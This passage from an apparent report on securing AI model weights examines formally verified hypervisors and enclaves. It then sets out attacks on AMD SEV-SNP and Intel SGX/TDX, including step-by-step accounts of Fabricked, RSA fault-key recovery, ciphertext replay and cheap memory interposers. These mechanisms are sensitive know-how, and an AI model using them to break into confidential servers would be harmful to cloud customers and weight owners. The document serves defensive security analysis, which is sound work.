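The proof assumes that a chip enforces the new memory protections as Arm's architecture describes them, but other companies design many of those chips. The firmware has also changed since the proof. Fox and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Arm, used a method that takes less work and is easier to repeat for new versions. They proved security for the specification in HOL4, another proof assistant, then compared the C code with the specification using CBMC, a tool that checks every execution up to a fixed length.

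### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon now uses this kind of proof in a commercial cloud. The Nitro Isolation Engine, announced in December 2025, is a small Rust program that sits beneath the rest of the Nitro hypervisor on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. It alone controls the second set of page tables. The larger part of the hypervisor has to go through it, much as the untrusted part of SeKVM has to go through SeKVM's trusted core. The engine runs on Amazon's new general-purpose instances, which have up to 192 cores each, according to InfoQ (2026).

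In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced the proof to other researchers. The team defined μRust, a restricted subset of Rust, and formally defined its meaning in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used to verify seL4. They then specified each operation in separation logic, a way of reasoning about memory in which a statement about one part holds whatever happens to the rest. They proved that each verified operation meets its specification, always finishes, never hits a run-time error and never accesses memory out of bounds. Their confidentiality theorem has the same general form as the definition above, with an exception for declassified information. For integrity, they proved that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

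The locks and barriers that coordinate the cores have separate proofs, in the tools Iris and Verus.

Amazon's statements differ on how much of the engine the proof covers. Mulligan's announcement claimed correctness "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues wrote in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof covers the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility requests and part of fault handling, but not yet PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. By then the proof had grown from about 260,000 lines to 330,000. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, also limits the claim to starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

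The narrower version is the one to rely on. It omits something that matters for model weights, because GPUs normally attach to a server as PCI devices.

Outsiders can check some of this. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the Isabelle library that the proofs are built on, and PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a tutorial where researchers could try proofs on examples from the project. AWS (2026) also says its technical white paper is open for public review. InfoQ reported that customers would get access to the source code and the proofs, but Saidi, writing when the engine became generally available, still describes a plan to give third parties access and gives no date. The independent review by NCC Group that AWS cites dates from 2023, before the engine existed.

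Even with the source code, a customer would need to know that the server is running the verified program. The engine limits what Amazon's staff could do, because it would still constrain an employee who hijacked the upper part of the hypervisor. But Amazon builds and installs the engine. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) assumes that the hypervisor behaves correctly and isn't malicious. The proof supports only the assumption of correct behavior, and only for the operations it covers.

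Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. In 2021, Columbia Engineering had called SeKVM the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* makes the more careful claim that Nitro's is the first formally verified hypervisor deployed in a commercial cloud.

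### Proofs about models

All the proofs so far are about runnable code. A proof about a description of a system may reveal mistakes in the design, but it can't rule out mistakes in the product.

Weerasena and colleagues built a formal model of AMD SEV from AMD's public specifications and reference implementations, not from the firmware in the chips. The model is about 1,360 lines of Rosette, a language that turns questions about a program into problems for the Z3 solver. Checking 23 properties took under 40 seconds in total on a small computer. All 14 confidentiality and all 7 integrity properties held. For example, a guest can't access another guest's page or skip a stage of its own launch.

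One of the two availability properties failed. The hypervisor can always regain control, but a guest that is ready to run is not guaranteed to ever make progress. The operator was already known to be able to withhold processor time, so this is not a new flaw.

The results are weaker evidence about real servers than the figures make them appear. The model represents encryption largely as flags and table entries, and it assumes that the cloud company has set up the secure processor correctly. The general definition of confidentiality compares pairs of runs, but the solver checked separate, simpler properties, which only an informal argument connects to that definition.

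At least one property also seems not to match the hardware. The model guarantees that a SEV-SNP guest doesn't start running until it has been attested and has received its secrets, but in the usual launch sequence the guest is already running when these steps happen. Such a mismatch doesn't make the chips insecure, but it shows why somebody has to compare the model with the device.

Cerisier also concerns a model, and it takes on a problem that the monitor proofs leave open. They show that nobody can tamper with an enclave, but not what a client may conclude from a valid report. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, present a program logic for this, which is a set of rules for proving statements of the form

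{P} C {Q}

meaning that if P holds before program C runs, Q holds afterwards. The usual rules require the text of C. A client that uses an enclave has to go through software whose text it doesn't know, such as an operating system that starts the enclave and carries the messages.

The logic solves this with a "universal contract", a statement that holds for any code whatever. It works because the underlying machine uses hardware capabilities, pointers that carry their own limits and that no program can forge. In the simplest example, an enclave computes the number 42 and signs it, and the proof goes like this:

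1. The person doing the proof chooses a promise for the enclave with a given code hash, here that every value it signs is 42.
2. They prove that the enclave's code keeps this promise, which is ordinary reasoning about known code.
3. When the client calls the unknown software, they apply the universal contract. It guarantees that anything the software returns with a valid signature from that enclave satisfies the promise.
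4. The client checks the signature and the code hash, so it can rely on the value being 42.

For model weights, a more useful guarantee would be that every public key the enclave signs belongs to a private key that never leaves the enclave. That would partly answer Rescorla's question about which properties of the code a client should look for. Rousseau and colleagues prove their results in Rocq for three small applications, including two enclaves that attest each other. The machine is idealised and loosely based on an experimental extension of RISC-V, and the attestation takes place within one computer. No commercial enclave comes with such a logic yet.

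### Tyche and nested isolation

Most enclaves give everything inside them the same level of trust. But the owner of a model may not trust users with the weights, and users may not trust the owner's software with their prompts. In *Tyche*, Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that lets isolated domains create others inside themselves.

Tyche uses capabilities, as seL4 does. A domain that holds a region of memory can alias part of it, which creates a shared view, or carve out part of it, which removes that part from the domain's own view. It can then send the new region to another domain. A region starts out exclusive only if an unbroken chain of carves connects it to the machine's original memory. Tyche's attestation reports list which regions are exclusive and which are shared, so a client can see who else has access.

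In one test, the cloud's Linux system created a virtual machine for the user, and the virtual machine created an enclave for the model. The weights arrived encrypted, and the enclave decrypted them in exclusive memory that neither the user nor the cloud company could read. The enclave had no network or file access and shared memory only with the user's virtual machine, so the model's software couldn't send the prompts anywhere else. The model ran about 2 percent slower than on plain Linux.

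The model was a compressed Llama with one billion weights, running on four threads of a desktop processor. Ghosn and colleagues leave GPUs to future work. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, and Tyche does little about side channels apart from flushing some state when it switches domains.

Tyche has not been formally verified. Its developers wrote the core without Rust's unsafe features and test it continually with random inputs. The core has about 4,000 lines of code and the x86 part another 6,000, for a total close to seL4's size. At seL4's initial ratio of 24 lines of proof per line of code, verifying Tyche would take about 240,000 lines of proof, close to the number Amazon has written. This estimate is rough because Tyche runs on many processor cores, which makes a proof harder, while Rust makes some of the reasoning easier.

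### When a proved design fails

VRASED is the best-known cautionary example about relying on such proofs. Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) designed it for microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances, which have no page tables. VRASED keeps a secret attestation key in memory that only one fixed program may read. A small circuit beside the processor monitors the processor's signals and resets the chip if anything else tries to use the key. The researchers checked the circuit with a model checker, used a hash function that others had already verified, and proved that the combination provides secure attestation.

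*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) reports attacks on the published implementations of VRASED and of Sancus-V, another microcontroller design with a security proof. Most of the attacks worked because the real processor did things that its model did not, or because the attacker had abilities that the model left out. For example, a device that uses direct memory access competes with the processor for the memory bus, and the resulting delays reveal when the processor is using memory.

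The proofs are arguably still useful even though attackers don't have to stay inside the model, because verification limits where faults can occur. An attack on a verified system has to exploit a false assumption, and once somebody has found it, the designers can correct the model and see which parts of the proof break. An unverified monitor can fail because of a false assumption too, but also because of a bug in any line of its code. The two flaws in seL4's unproved code and AMD's oversight in the VeriSMo case both fit this view.

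That defence holds only if somebody tests the assumptions against the actual device. It is also weaker for assumptions nobody has written down, and even seL4's published list leaves out the restriction to one core.

### Joining the theorems

A guarantee for a whole server needs several such theorems to fit together. Suppose the theorem about a monitor shows that assumptions A₁ imply guarantee G₁, and the theorem about a kernel inside the enclave shows that A₂ imply G₂. To get G₂ for the whole system, somebody also has to prove

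A₁ and G₁ together imply A₂

This step is easy to overlook, and it would partly fail for seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine. seL4 can guarantee each domain a fixed share of processor time only when it controls the processor, and inside an enclave the hypervisor controls it. The confidentiality proof also assumes a timer that behaves like ordinary hardware, but a hypervisor can interrupt the guest at any time. Integrity should carry over better because it mostly requires private memory to stay as the kernel left it. The theorems also use different definitions of confidentiality and come from different proof tools, so one cannot simply be imported into another.

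For a GPU server that holds model weights, a complete theorem would have to join at least the following parts.

| Part | Closest existing proof | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory checks and encryption | Models such as the one of SEV | A proof that the chip matches the model |
| Monitor or firmware that creates enclaves | Komodo and the early Arm firmware | The same for Intel's TDX module and AMD's firmware as shipped |
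| Kernel inside the enclave | seL4 on one core | Isolation proofs for many cores, or for anything like Linux |
| Device management and drivers | None for a GPU | Nitro's PCI management, and GPU drivers altogether |
| GPU hardware and firmware | None for isolation | A public specification to start from, then the proof |
| Attestation and the release of keys | Protocol models and Cerisier | A link to the programs that run the protocol |
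| Software that serves the model | None | A proof that it sends out answers but not weights |
| Timing | The 2023 theorem for one core | Shared caches on servers, and GPUs |

Verifying multicore software is now possible in principle. SeKVM, the Arm firmware and Yale's research kernel CertiKOS all have multicore proofs. But no kernel that could run today's inference software has one.

GPUs are further behind. Nvidia has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove the absence of certain run-time errors, but this is much weaker than a proof that one customer's data stay separate from another's. The weights are in the GPU's memory nearly all the time they are in use, so the least verified part of the server holds the whole terabyte. A signing service needs no GPU and hardly any drivers, and it can run on a single core, so most of the gaps in the table that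 look hardest to close don't apply to it.

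## Attacks by whoever controls the host software

Researchers have tested enclaves for years by acting as a hostile server operator, and they have extracted secrets from Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Most recent attacks target SEV-SNP, but that doesn't necessarily make it weaker than TDX. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, looked at both companies' designs but soon gave up on Intel's because its mechanism for checking the memory set-up is proprietary and undocumented.

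An enclave can withstand its host only if the start-up procedure actually switches the protections on and the processor then runs the enclave's instructions as written, leaves no secrets where the host can find them, and encrypts memory in a way that reveals nothing about the contents. Attackers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

### Start-up that only appears to succeed

AMD's EPYC server processors consist of several small chips joined by an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric. When a core or the secure processor sends a request to an address, the fabric routes it either to a memory chip or to a device such as a network card, following rules in its registers. The secure processor sets the rules for memory. The motherboard's firmware (UEFI or BIOS) sets the rules for devices, because those rules depend on what is plugged into the board. AMD's threat model treats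 this firmware as hostile, since the host operator can replace it.

Schlüter and colleagues first confirmed that they could replace it. They swapped an unneeded firmware module for their own code, which showed a pattern on the motherboard's two-digit display, and SEV-SNP still switched on as usual. Their attack, Fabricked, then works like this:

1. The malicious firmware skips two calls that would have made the secure processor lock the routing registers.
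2. The attacker adds a device rule that covers the location of the Reverse Map Table (RMP), the table that records who owns each page of memory.
3. The secure processor starts SEV-SNP and writes the table's first entries. The fabric applies device rules before memory rules, even to the secure processor's requests, so these writes never reach memory.
4. The table stays full of zeros, and the secure processor reports that SEV-SNP is ready.

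The hypervisor could then read and write the memory of any confidential virtual machine on the server. In one demonstration, the researchers switched on debugging for a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let them decrypt its memory without the machine detecting it. In another, they forged attestation reports to make a malicious program appear trusted.

The attack worked every time and needed neither physical access nor code running inside the victim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers tested it on Zen 5, AMD's current generation of server processors. AMD also issued patches for Zen 3 and Zen 4, the only earlier generations with SEV-SNP. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025, accepted it as a vulnerability, and published guidance in April 2026.

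Seven months later, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers announced Mior, which gets around the same step. The researchers believed that the secure processor reads the table back to check it, so discarding the writes would not work. Instead, they sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was never set up.

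The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless program. Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which any server for large models contains. The researchers ran it on one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected too. AMD lists fixed secure-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in December.

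Mior is unrelated to Fabricked's flaw and to the fix for it. ETH Zurich researchers have also found other ways to mislead the secure processor or corrupt its table:

- *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploits a circular problem. The table protects memory, including the memory it occupies, but it can't do so until somebody has set it up. The attack compromises all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on Zen 3, 4 and 5.
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the one that manages power. This tricked the secure processor into writing values of the attacker's choice to memory, a confused deputy attack on the most trusted part of the chip.
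- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, reconfigured a hardware bridge so that the secure processor's view of memory no longer matched the main cores' caches. They could then read and write inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation in full.

Formal analysis of SEV-SNP had not ruled these attacks out. Horvat (2024) describes a mathematical model of its software interface, covering attestation, key derivation, page swapping and migration between servers. Most of the critical security properties held in the model, and the main weakness was that messages between a virtual machine and the secure processor are not tied to a particular platform. But the model does not cover the hardware beneath that interface, which determines whether the secure processor's writes reach memory.

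### Flaws in the trusted software

In those attacks, the host gave false information to genuine AMD code. CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD checks microcode, let the host replace part of the trusted code itself.

AMD signs its microcode updates, and the processor is supposed to reject any others. To save work, a signature covers a short hash of the update and not the whole update. If H is the hash function, a signature on an update u is also valid for any other update u′ with

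H(u′) = H(u)

A secure hash function makes such a u′ practically impossible to find. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD had used an insecure one, which let an attacker with administrator rights on the host load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. Google's demonstration made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4, and a key generated from such numbers would be easy to guess. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the two companies made the flaw public in February 2025.

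Intel is less exposed to hostile motherboard firmware because it supplies signed software for checking each platform's set-up. Users therefore depend more on Intel's own code, especially the TDX module. Google's first review of the module, in 2023, confirmed 10 flaws. Google and Intel then reviewed version 1.5 together and reported five more vulnerabilities in February 2026. The most serious concerned live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. While the new server was importing the virtual machine, a hostile host could change it into one that allowed debugging, and then read everything in it. Intel fixed the flaws.

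It is unclear whether such findings count for or against the module. A review that finds five flaws gets them fixed, and few vendors invite this kind of scrutiny. But these flaws were found in a second review, after new features had been added, which suggests that the module changes too quickly for any single review to show that it is secure. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed further critical flaws in TDX software in November 2026, as part of a batch of more than 200 vulnerabilities from Intel and AMD. Fixes for some of that batch were still pending or unavailable.

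### Making the enclave run the wrong thing

An attacker who can't read an enclave's memory may still be able to make its program go wrong. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed one such attack, StackWarp, in January 2026. It works through the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses to return to after each subroutine. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack.

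AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that tracks the stack pointer in advance to save time. The researchers found an undocumented control bit that a hypervisor can change while the victim is running. If the attacker has a program on the other hyperthread of the same core, changing this bit at the right moment shifts the victim's stack pointer. The victim then returns to the wrong place or uses the wrong data. Neither memory encryption nor the RMP prevents this, because the victim uses only its own memory.

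*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes the manipulation as deterministic, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on luck to cause a fault. The researchers used it to get past a password prompt, run code in the kernel of a confidential virtual machine, and recover an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature.

One signature can be enough because of a shortcut that most RSA software takes. The public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. A correct signature s on a message value m satisfies

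sᵉ ≡ m (mod n)

To save time, the program calculates the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combines the two results. Suppose a fault spoils only the part modulo q. The faulty signature s′ still satisfies the equation modulo p but not modulo q, so p divides s′ᵉ − m and q does not. Anyone who knows the message can then calculate

gcd(s′ᵉ − m, n) = p

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Dividing n by p gives q, and the private key follows from the two primes.

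A signing program can check every signature before sending it out, which takes little computation with RSA. This is a sensible precaution in any enclave, but it doesn't fully protect against StackWarp, since an attacker who controls where the program returns to might make it skip the check.

StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the attack was public, and scheduled April 2026 patches for some embedded processors. The Hacker News reported that Zhang also advised operators to turn off hyperthreading for virtual machines with high integrity requirements.

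AMD treated the flaw as minor. TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware* gives its severity score as 3.2 out of 10, and The Hacker News gives 4.6 under a newer version of the scoring system. TechRadar calls it a silver lining that the attacker first needs privileged control of the host. That is fair for an ordinary server, which such an attacker already controls, but SEV-SNP customers are paying for protection from exactly this attacker.

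The same institute had disclosed a forerunner, CacheWarp, in 2023. CacheWarp discarded changes still in the processor's cache, so the victim continued with old values from memory. Attackers could use this to break into encrypted virtual machines and gain full privileges inside them. Unmitigated Risk calls CacheWarp the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection.

The hypervisor can also abuse its legitimate powers. It has to deliver interrupts to a virtual machine, for example when a network packet arrives. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used fake interrupts to change the data and control flow of programs inside confidential virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* lists both SEV-SNP and TDX as targets. The virtual machine has to check which interrupts make sense, because it can't work without them.

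### Secrets left inside the processor

Memory encryption doesn't protect data already in the processor. In 2018, Foreshadow used speculative execution to read arbitrary memory belonging to SGX enclaves. In 2023, Downfall recovered stale data from registers shared between programs, including SGX enclaves, on Intel processors that were supposed to resist such leaks.

SKYFALL, announced in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, is a similar attack on AMD processors. It exploits a shortcut in the L1 data cache. Instead of searching every slot, or way, in a cache set, the processor guesses the way from a short hash of the address, called a µtag, and checks the full address slightly later. Two different addresses can have the same µtag, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it detects the mismatch.

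Earlier attacks used µtag collisions between ordinary virtual addresses, and AMD had introduced defences against them. *SKYFALL* reports that the processor also computes µtags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address in its own memory whose µtag matches that of data it is not allowed to read. The attacker can then infer the data from the timing of what the processor briefly does as a result of the match.

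The data still have to be in the cache. The researchers arranged this by deliberately making a virtual machine fail to start. Before the failure, the processor had already cached part of the machine's saved state, and it left those data in the cache without the usual cleanup. The hypervisor could then recover the saved register values.

With this method, the team extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They made the test easier than a real attack by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could stop at the same moment using SEV-Step, a known tool that lets a hypervisor advance a virtual machine in very small steps. That seems plausible, but they did not demonstrate it for this key. They also recovered decrypted microcode patches and protected memory belonging to System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode used by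 firmware.

AMD lists microcode dated 12 August 2026 for the flaw (CVE-2026-40671), and planned to deliver platform firmware to server makers in November. SKYFALL is well suited to stealing the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights, but it would be a poor way to copy a terabyte of weights because registers hold very little at a time.

Software can measure the processor's power use through a built-in interface. AMD's *Extracting VM Secrets through Power Side Channels on AMD SEV-ES and SEV-SNP* responds to PowerHooK, an attack that makes the processor speculatively repeat parts of the victim's program until the power readings reveal bytes of an encryption key. AMD considers it a new way to use known weaknesses and says that, on SEV-SNP, the attack needs access to the power interface. The owner of a virtual machine can require the host to turn that interface off.

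On Intel hardware, TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word in 2026 by tracking which parts of memory the tokenizer used as it split the text into tokens. The attack reveals the customer's data, not the weights, but it shows that a host can learn a lot about an AI service without breaking any encryption.

### What encrypted memory reveals

The hypervisor can read a SEV-SNP machine's memory in encrypted form on many chips. This would not matter if the ciphertext looked random each time, but it doesn't. AMD's memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes and is, in outline,

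C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with the virtual machine's key, T(a) is a value that depends on the address a, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Because of T(a), the same plaintext encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

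Suppose a signing program handles one bit of its key at a time and stores the current bit in a fixed place. The host sees only two different ciphertexts there, one for 0 and one for 1. By recording their order, the host learns the whole key once it works out which ciphertext means which bit. This works even if the program takes the same path and uses the same addresses whatever the key is, a common defense against cache-timing attacks, because the values it writes still depend on the key.

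Making the ciphertext depend on the address was meant to stop comparisons between different places in memory. But *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) points out that the hypervisor can have the secure processor move an encrypted page, which re-encrypts it for its new address. The hypervisor can therefore place a known block and then a secret one at the same address and see whether the ciphertexts match. A block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but only 256 remain if the attacker already knows 15 of its 16 bytes.

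HyperTheft used the ciphertext side channel to steal neural network weights in 2024. It recorded the ciphertext in memory while a protected network was running, and trained another network to produce weights from that ciphertext. These weights did the same job as the originals but were not an exact copy. This is still one of the few published thefts of model weights from an enclave. The attack worked on networks running on a CPU, so it is weaker evidence about large language models whose weights are in GPU memory.

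Mixing a counter into the encryption of each block would solve the problem completely, because the ciphertext would change with every write. But the processor would have to store all those counters and protect them from tampering, which is roughly why early SGX chips were limited to so little memory. AMD's newer processors have an optional feature with less overhead, called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory. Intel's TDX normally returns zeros when the hypervisor tries to read it.

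Ciphertext hiding stops software from using this channel, but it relies on the rest of SEV-SNP working. Both Mior tests succeeded with the feature switched on because the researchers read the memory through the secure processor's debugging commands and didn't need the ciphertext.

### How a version check works

AMD has released a fix or offered a setting for most of these flaws. The owner of the weights can't install a fix on somebody else's server, but can refuse to send secrets to a server that lacks it.

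A SEV-SNP attestation report contains a separate version number for each part of the trusted software, such as the secure processor's firmware and the microcode. If vᵢ is the reported version of part i, and mᵢ is the lowest version that the owner accepts, the rule is

accept only if vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every part i

A host can't claim a newer firmware version than it has, because the key that signs the attestation report depends on the firmware version, and old firmware cannot derive a newer version's key. The key management service automatically withholds the decryption key if any version number is too low.

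Some protections are settings, so a version number isn't enough. The report therefore also has flags that show, for instance, whether hyperthreading and ciphertext hiding are on. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD gives the minimum firmware for each processor family and the flag that an owner should look for. (That flaw requires physical access, so AMD considers it outside SEV-SNP's threat model and describes the fix as an extra precaution.)

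Requiring the patched firmware version should work even against Fabricked and Mior, which forge attestation reports. These attacks falsify the virtual machine's measurement, but the secure processor still runs AMD's genuine firmware and includes its real version in the report. An owner who requires the patched version would therefore reject a report from unpatched firmware, whatever measurement it contained. Malicious microcode is harder to defend against because the attacker has replaced part of the trusted software.

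A version check does not help if a flaw exposes a secret built into the chip. In March 2026, a researcher extracted a root SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-cost processor for small computers. According to Unmitigated Risk, the key is in hardware fuses, so no patch can change it.

### How long users stayed exposed

| Flaw | First fix from AMD | Made public | Later fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not listed |
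| StackWarp | July 2025 | January 2026 | October 2025, and April 2026 for some embedded chips |
| Fabricked | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Not listed |
| SKYFALL | August 2026 | November 2026 | Platform firmware planned for November 2026 |
| Mior | August 2026 | November 2026 | Platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

AMD had known about Fabricked for about eight months when it published its guidance. During those months, the owner of the weights could follow every recommendation, check every version number and still send them to a server whose operator could read them. Mior became public about a month before the planned release of the platform firmware to fix it. AMD told customers to get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, which has to test and release it before the cloud company can install it.

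Owners also have to raise their minimum versions. Doing this on the day a fix appears could shut out every server that hasn't been updated and take the model offline. Owners are therefore tempted to wait, as operators of attestation services have done in the past. According to Unmitigated Risk, the 2022 study SGX.Fail found that vulnerable machines kept their "TRUSTED" status for months after the flaws became public.

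The exposure lasted longer than these delays, because the flaws were in the processors before anybody reported them. AMD began selling processors with SEV-SNP in 2021. Since Fabricked affected all three generations, an operator who knew about it could apparently have read any SEV-SNP machine for about five years.

### Do the patches restore the claim?

This record could mean that the central claim is unsound. Unmitigated Risk argues that the failures are structural, because the industry used technology outside the setting it was designed for. Intel designed SGX for single-user desktop computers, where it guarded things like keys for film copy protection, and the industry then moved it to servers that many customers share.

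This explains a good deal about SGX but less about SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel designed for the cloud. The blog's answer is that both technologies still share caches and other parts of the processor with the host. That is true, and it fits SKYFALL and StackWarp, but Fabricked and Mior don't involve shared caches. They worked because AMD lets untrusted firmware configure the hardware that its most trusted component depends on, and then tries to check the result. A better structural argument would be that a server processor has so many configurable parts that even its maker doesn't know every combination that breaks the protection.

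The opposing view is that patches and version checks together restore the claim. Every system has flaws, but enclaves at least let the customer see which fixes a server has. An ordinary cloud server doesn't, and its operator can read the memory without exploiting a flaw.

This second view holds up well when the attacker is a rogue employee or a criminal who has broken into the cloud company's systems. These attackers mostly rely on published attacks, and a strict version check blocks those attacks once fixes are out. Fabricked and Mior also require the attacker to replace a server's firmware and restart the server, which a well-run company may notice.

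It holds up much less well against a state-backed group that searches for flaws itself. A few academics, mostly at one university, found five ways to corrupt SEV-SNP's page table or mislead its secure processor in little more than a year. Mior, one of the later attacks, still needed only a modified BIOS and a graphics card, which suggests that such flaws are not close to running out. A well-funded agency could probably have found some of these five too, and would have had no reason to tell AMD.

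A patch also helps more with signing keys than with model weights. If a key may have leaked, its owner can revoke it and generate a new one on a patched server, but nobody can recall weights that were copied before the patch.

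## Attacks with physical access to memory

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, and all data moving between them and the processor crosses exposed metal contacts. Someone who can open the machine can insert an interposer there, a small circuit board that records or alters the traffic. AMD and Intel could patch most of the flaws that hostile host software exploited, but most interposer attacks exploit the memory encryption itself, which is built into the silicon.

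### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which has the same general form as AMD's encryption:

C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

As before, P is a 16-byte block of plaintext, C is its ciphertext and T(a) depends on the address a. E(K₁, ·) is encryption with AES, a standard cipher, under the key K₁. T(a) is called the tweak, and in the standard version of XTS it comes from a second key K₂:

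T(a) = E(K₂, i) ⊗ αʲ

Here i is the number of the memory unit that contains the block, j is the block's position in that unit, and multiplying by αʲ gives each position a different tweak. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the encryption is deterministic.

Suppose a toy version uses 4-bit blocks, address A has tweak 3, address B has tweak 5, and the cipher turns 2 into 4, 3 into 14 and 5 into 9. A program stores the number of remaining password attempts at address A.

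| Event | Plaintext | After XOR with tweak | After cipher | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts the count at A | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| User makes five wrong guesses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| User guesses correctly, count resets | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Program copies the count to B | 6 | 3 | 14 | 11 |

An attacker recording the traffic to address A sees the ciphertexts 10, 7 and 10, and can tell without any key that the first and third encrypt the same value. If the attacker also knows that the count starts at 6, they know that 10 stands for 6 at that address. An attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings this way.

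A dictionary is useful only if the program chooses from a small number of values. A signing program often looks up values in a short table, so this method works well for recovering keys. It would work poorly for model weights, because a 16-byte block can hold sixteen 8-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list.

### Old data that still decrypt

In a replay attack, the attacker puts an old value back in memory. After the five wrong guesses, memory contains 7, and the attacker replaces it with the 10 recorded earlier. When the program reads the count, the processor calculates 10 ⊕ 3 = 9, reverses the cipher to get 5, and calculates 5 ⊕ 3 = 6. The program then allows six more attempts, and the attacker can repeat the replay indefinitely.

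An attacker can replay an old ciphertext without knowing what it or the new one means. A check for altered ciphertext might not detect the replay, because the old ciphertext is still valid for that address. The processor also needs a freshness check to detect that a newer value exists.

An attacker can also write arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to noise if there is no integrity check. In *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms*, Buhren, Gueron and colleagues (2016) imitated AMD's early memory encryption in software and used such faults to extract a GnuPG user's private RSA key. The team, which included an Intel employee, concluded that encryption alone was not enough against active attackers.

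The counters and hash tree in early SGX chips prevented these attacks. According to *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017), the processor aborted any read that failed the tree's check, so the bad data never reached the last-level cache. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's later change as a step back, made to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

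### From $170,000 to $159

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used an interposer and a signal analyser to find out which memory addresses an enclave was using. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for such equipment and note that companies using enclaves often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. Five newer attacks have made that argument hard to defend.

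| Attack | Made public | Equipment | Memory | Processor protections attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Under $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP | Fake attestation reports, backdoors in virtual machines |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Enclave data in plaintext, false attestation |
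| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation and signing keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory and false attestation on TDX, less on AMD |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The prices cover equipment but not the researchers' time, and DDRop's price is based on a batch of ten.

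BadRAM needs no interposer. Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, and the attacker changes this value so that the module appears larger to the computer. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cells. AMD's Reverse Map Table protects memory by address, so the host can use the second, unprotected address to overwrite a virtual machine's data or restore an old ciphertext. In ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers say they could "completely compromise the AMD SEV ecosystem".

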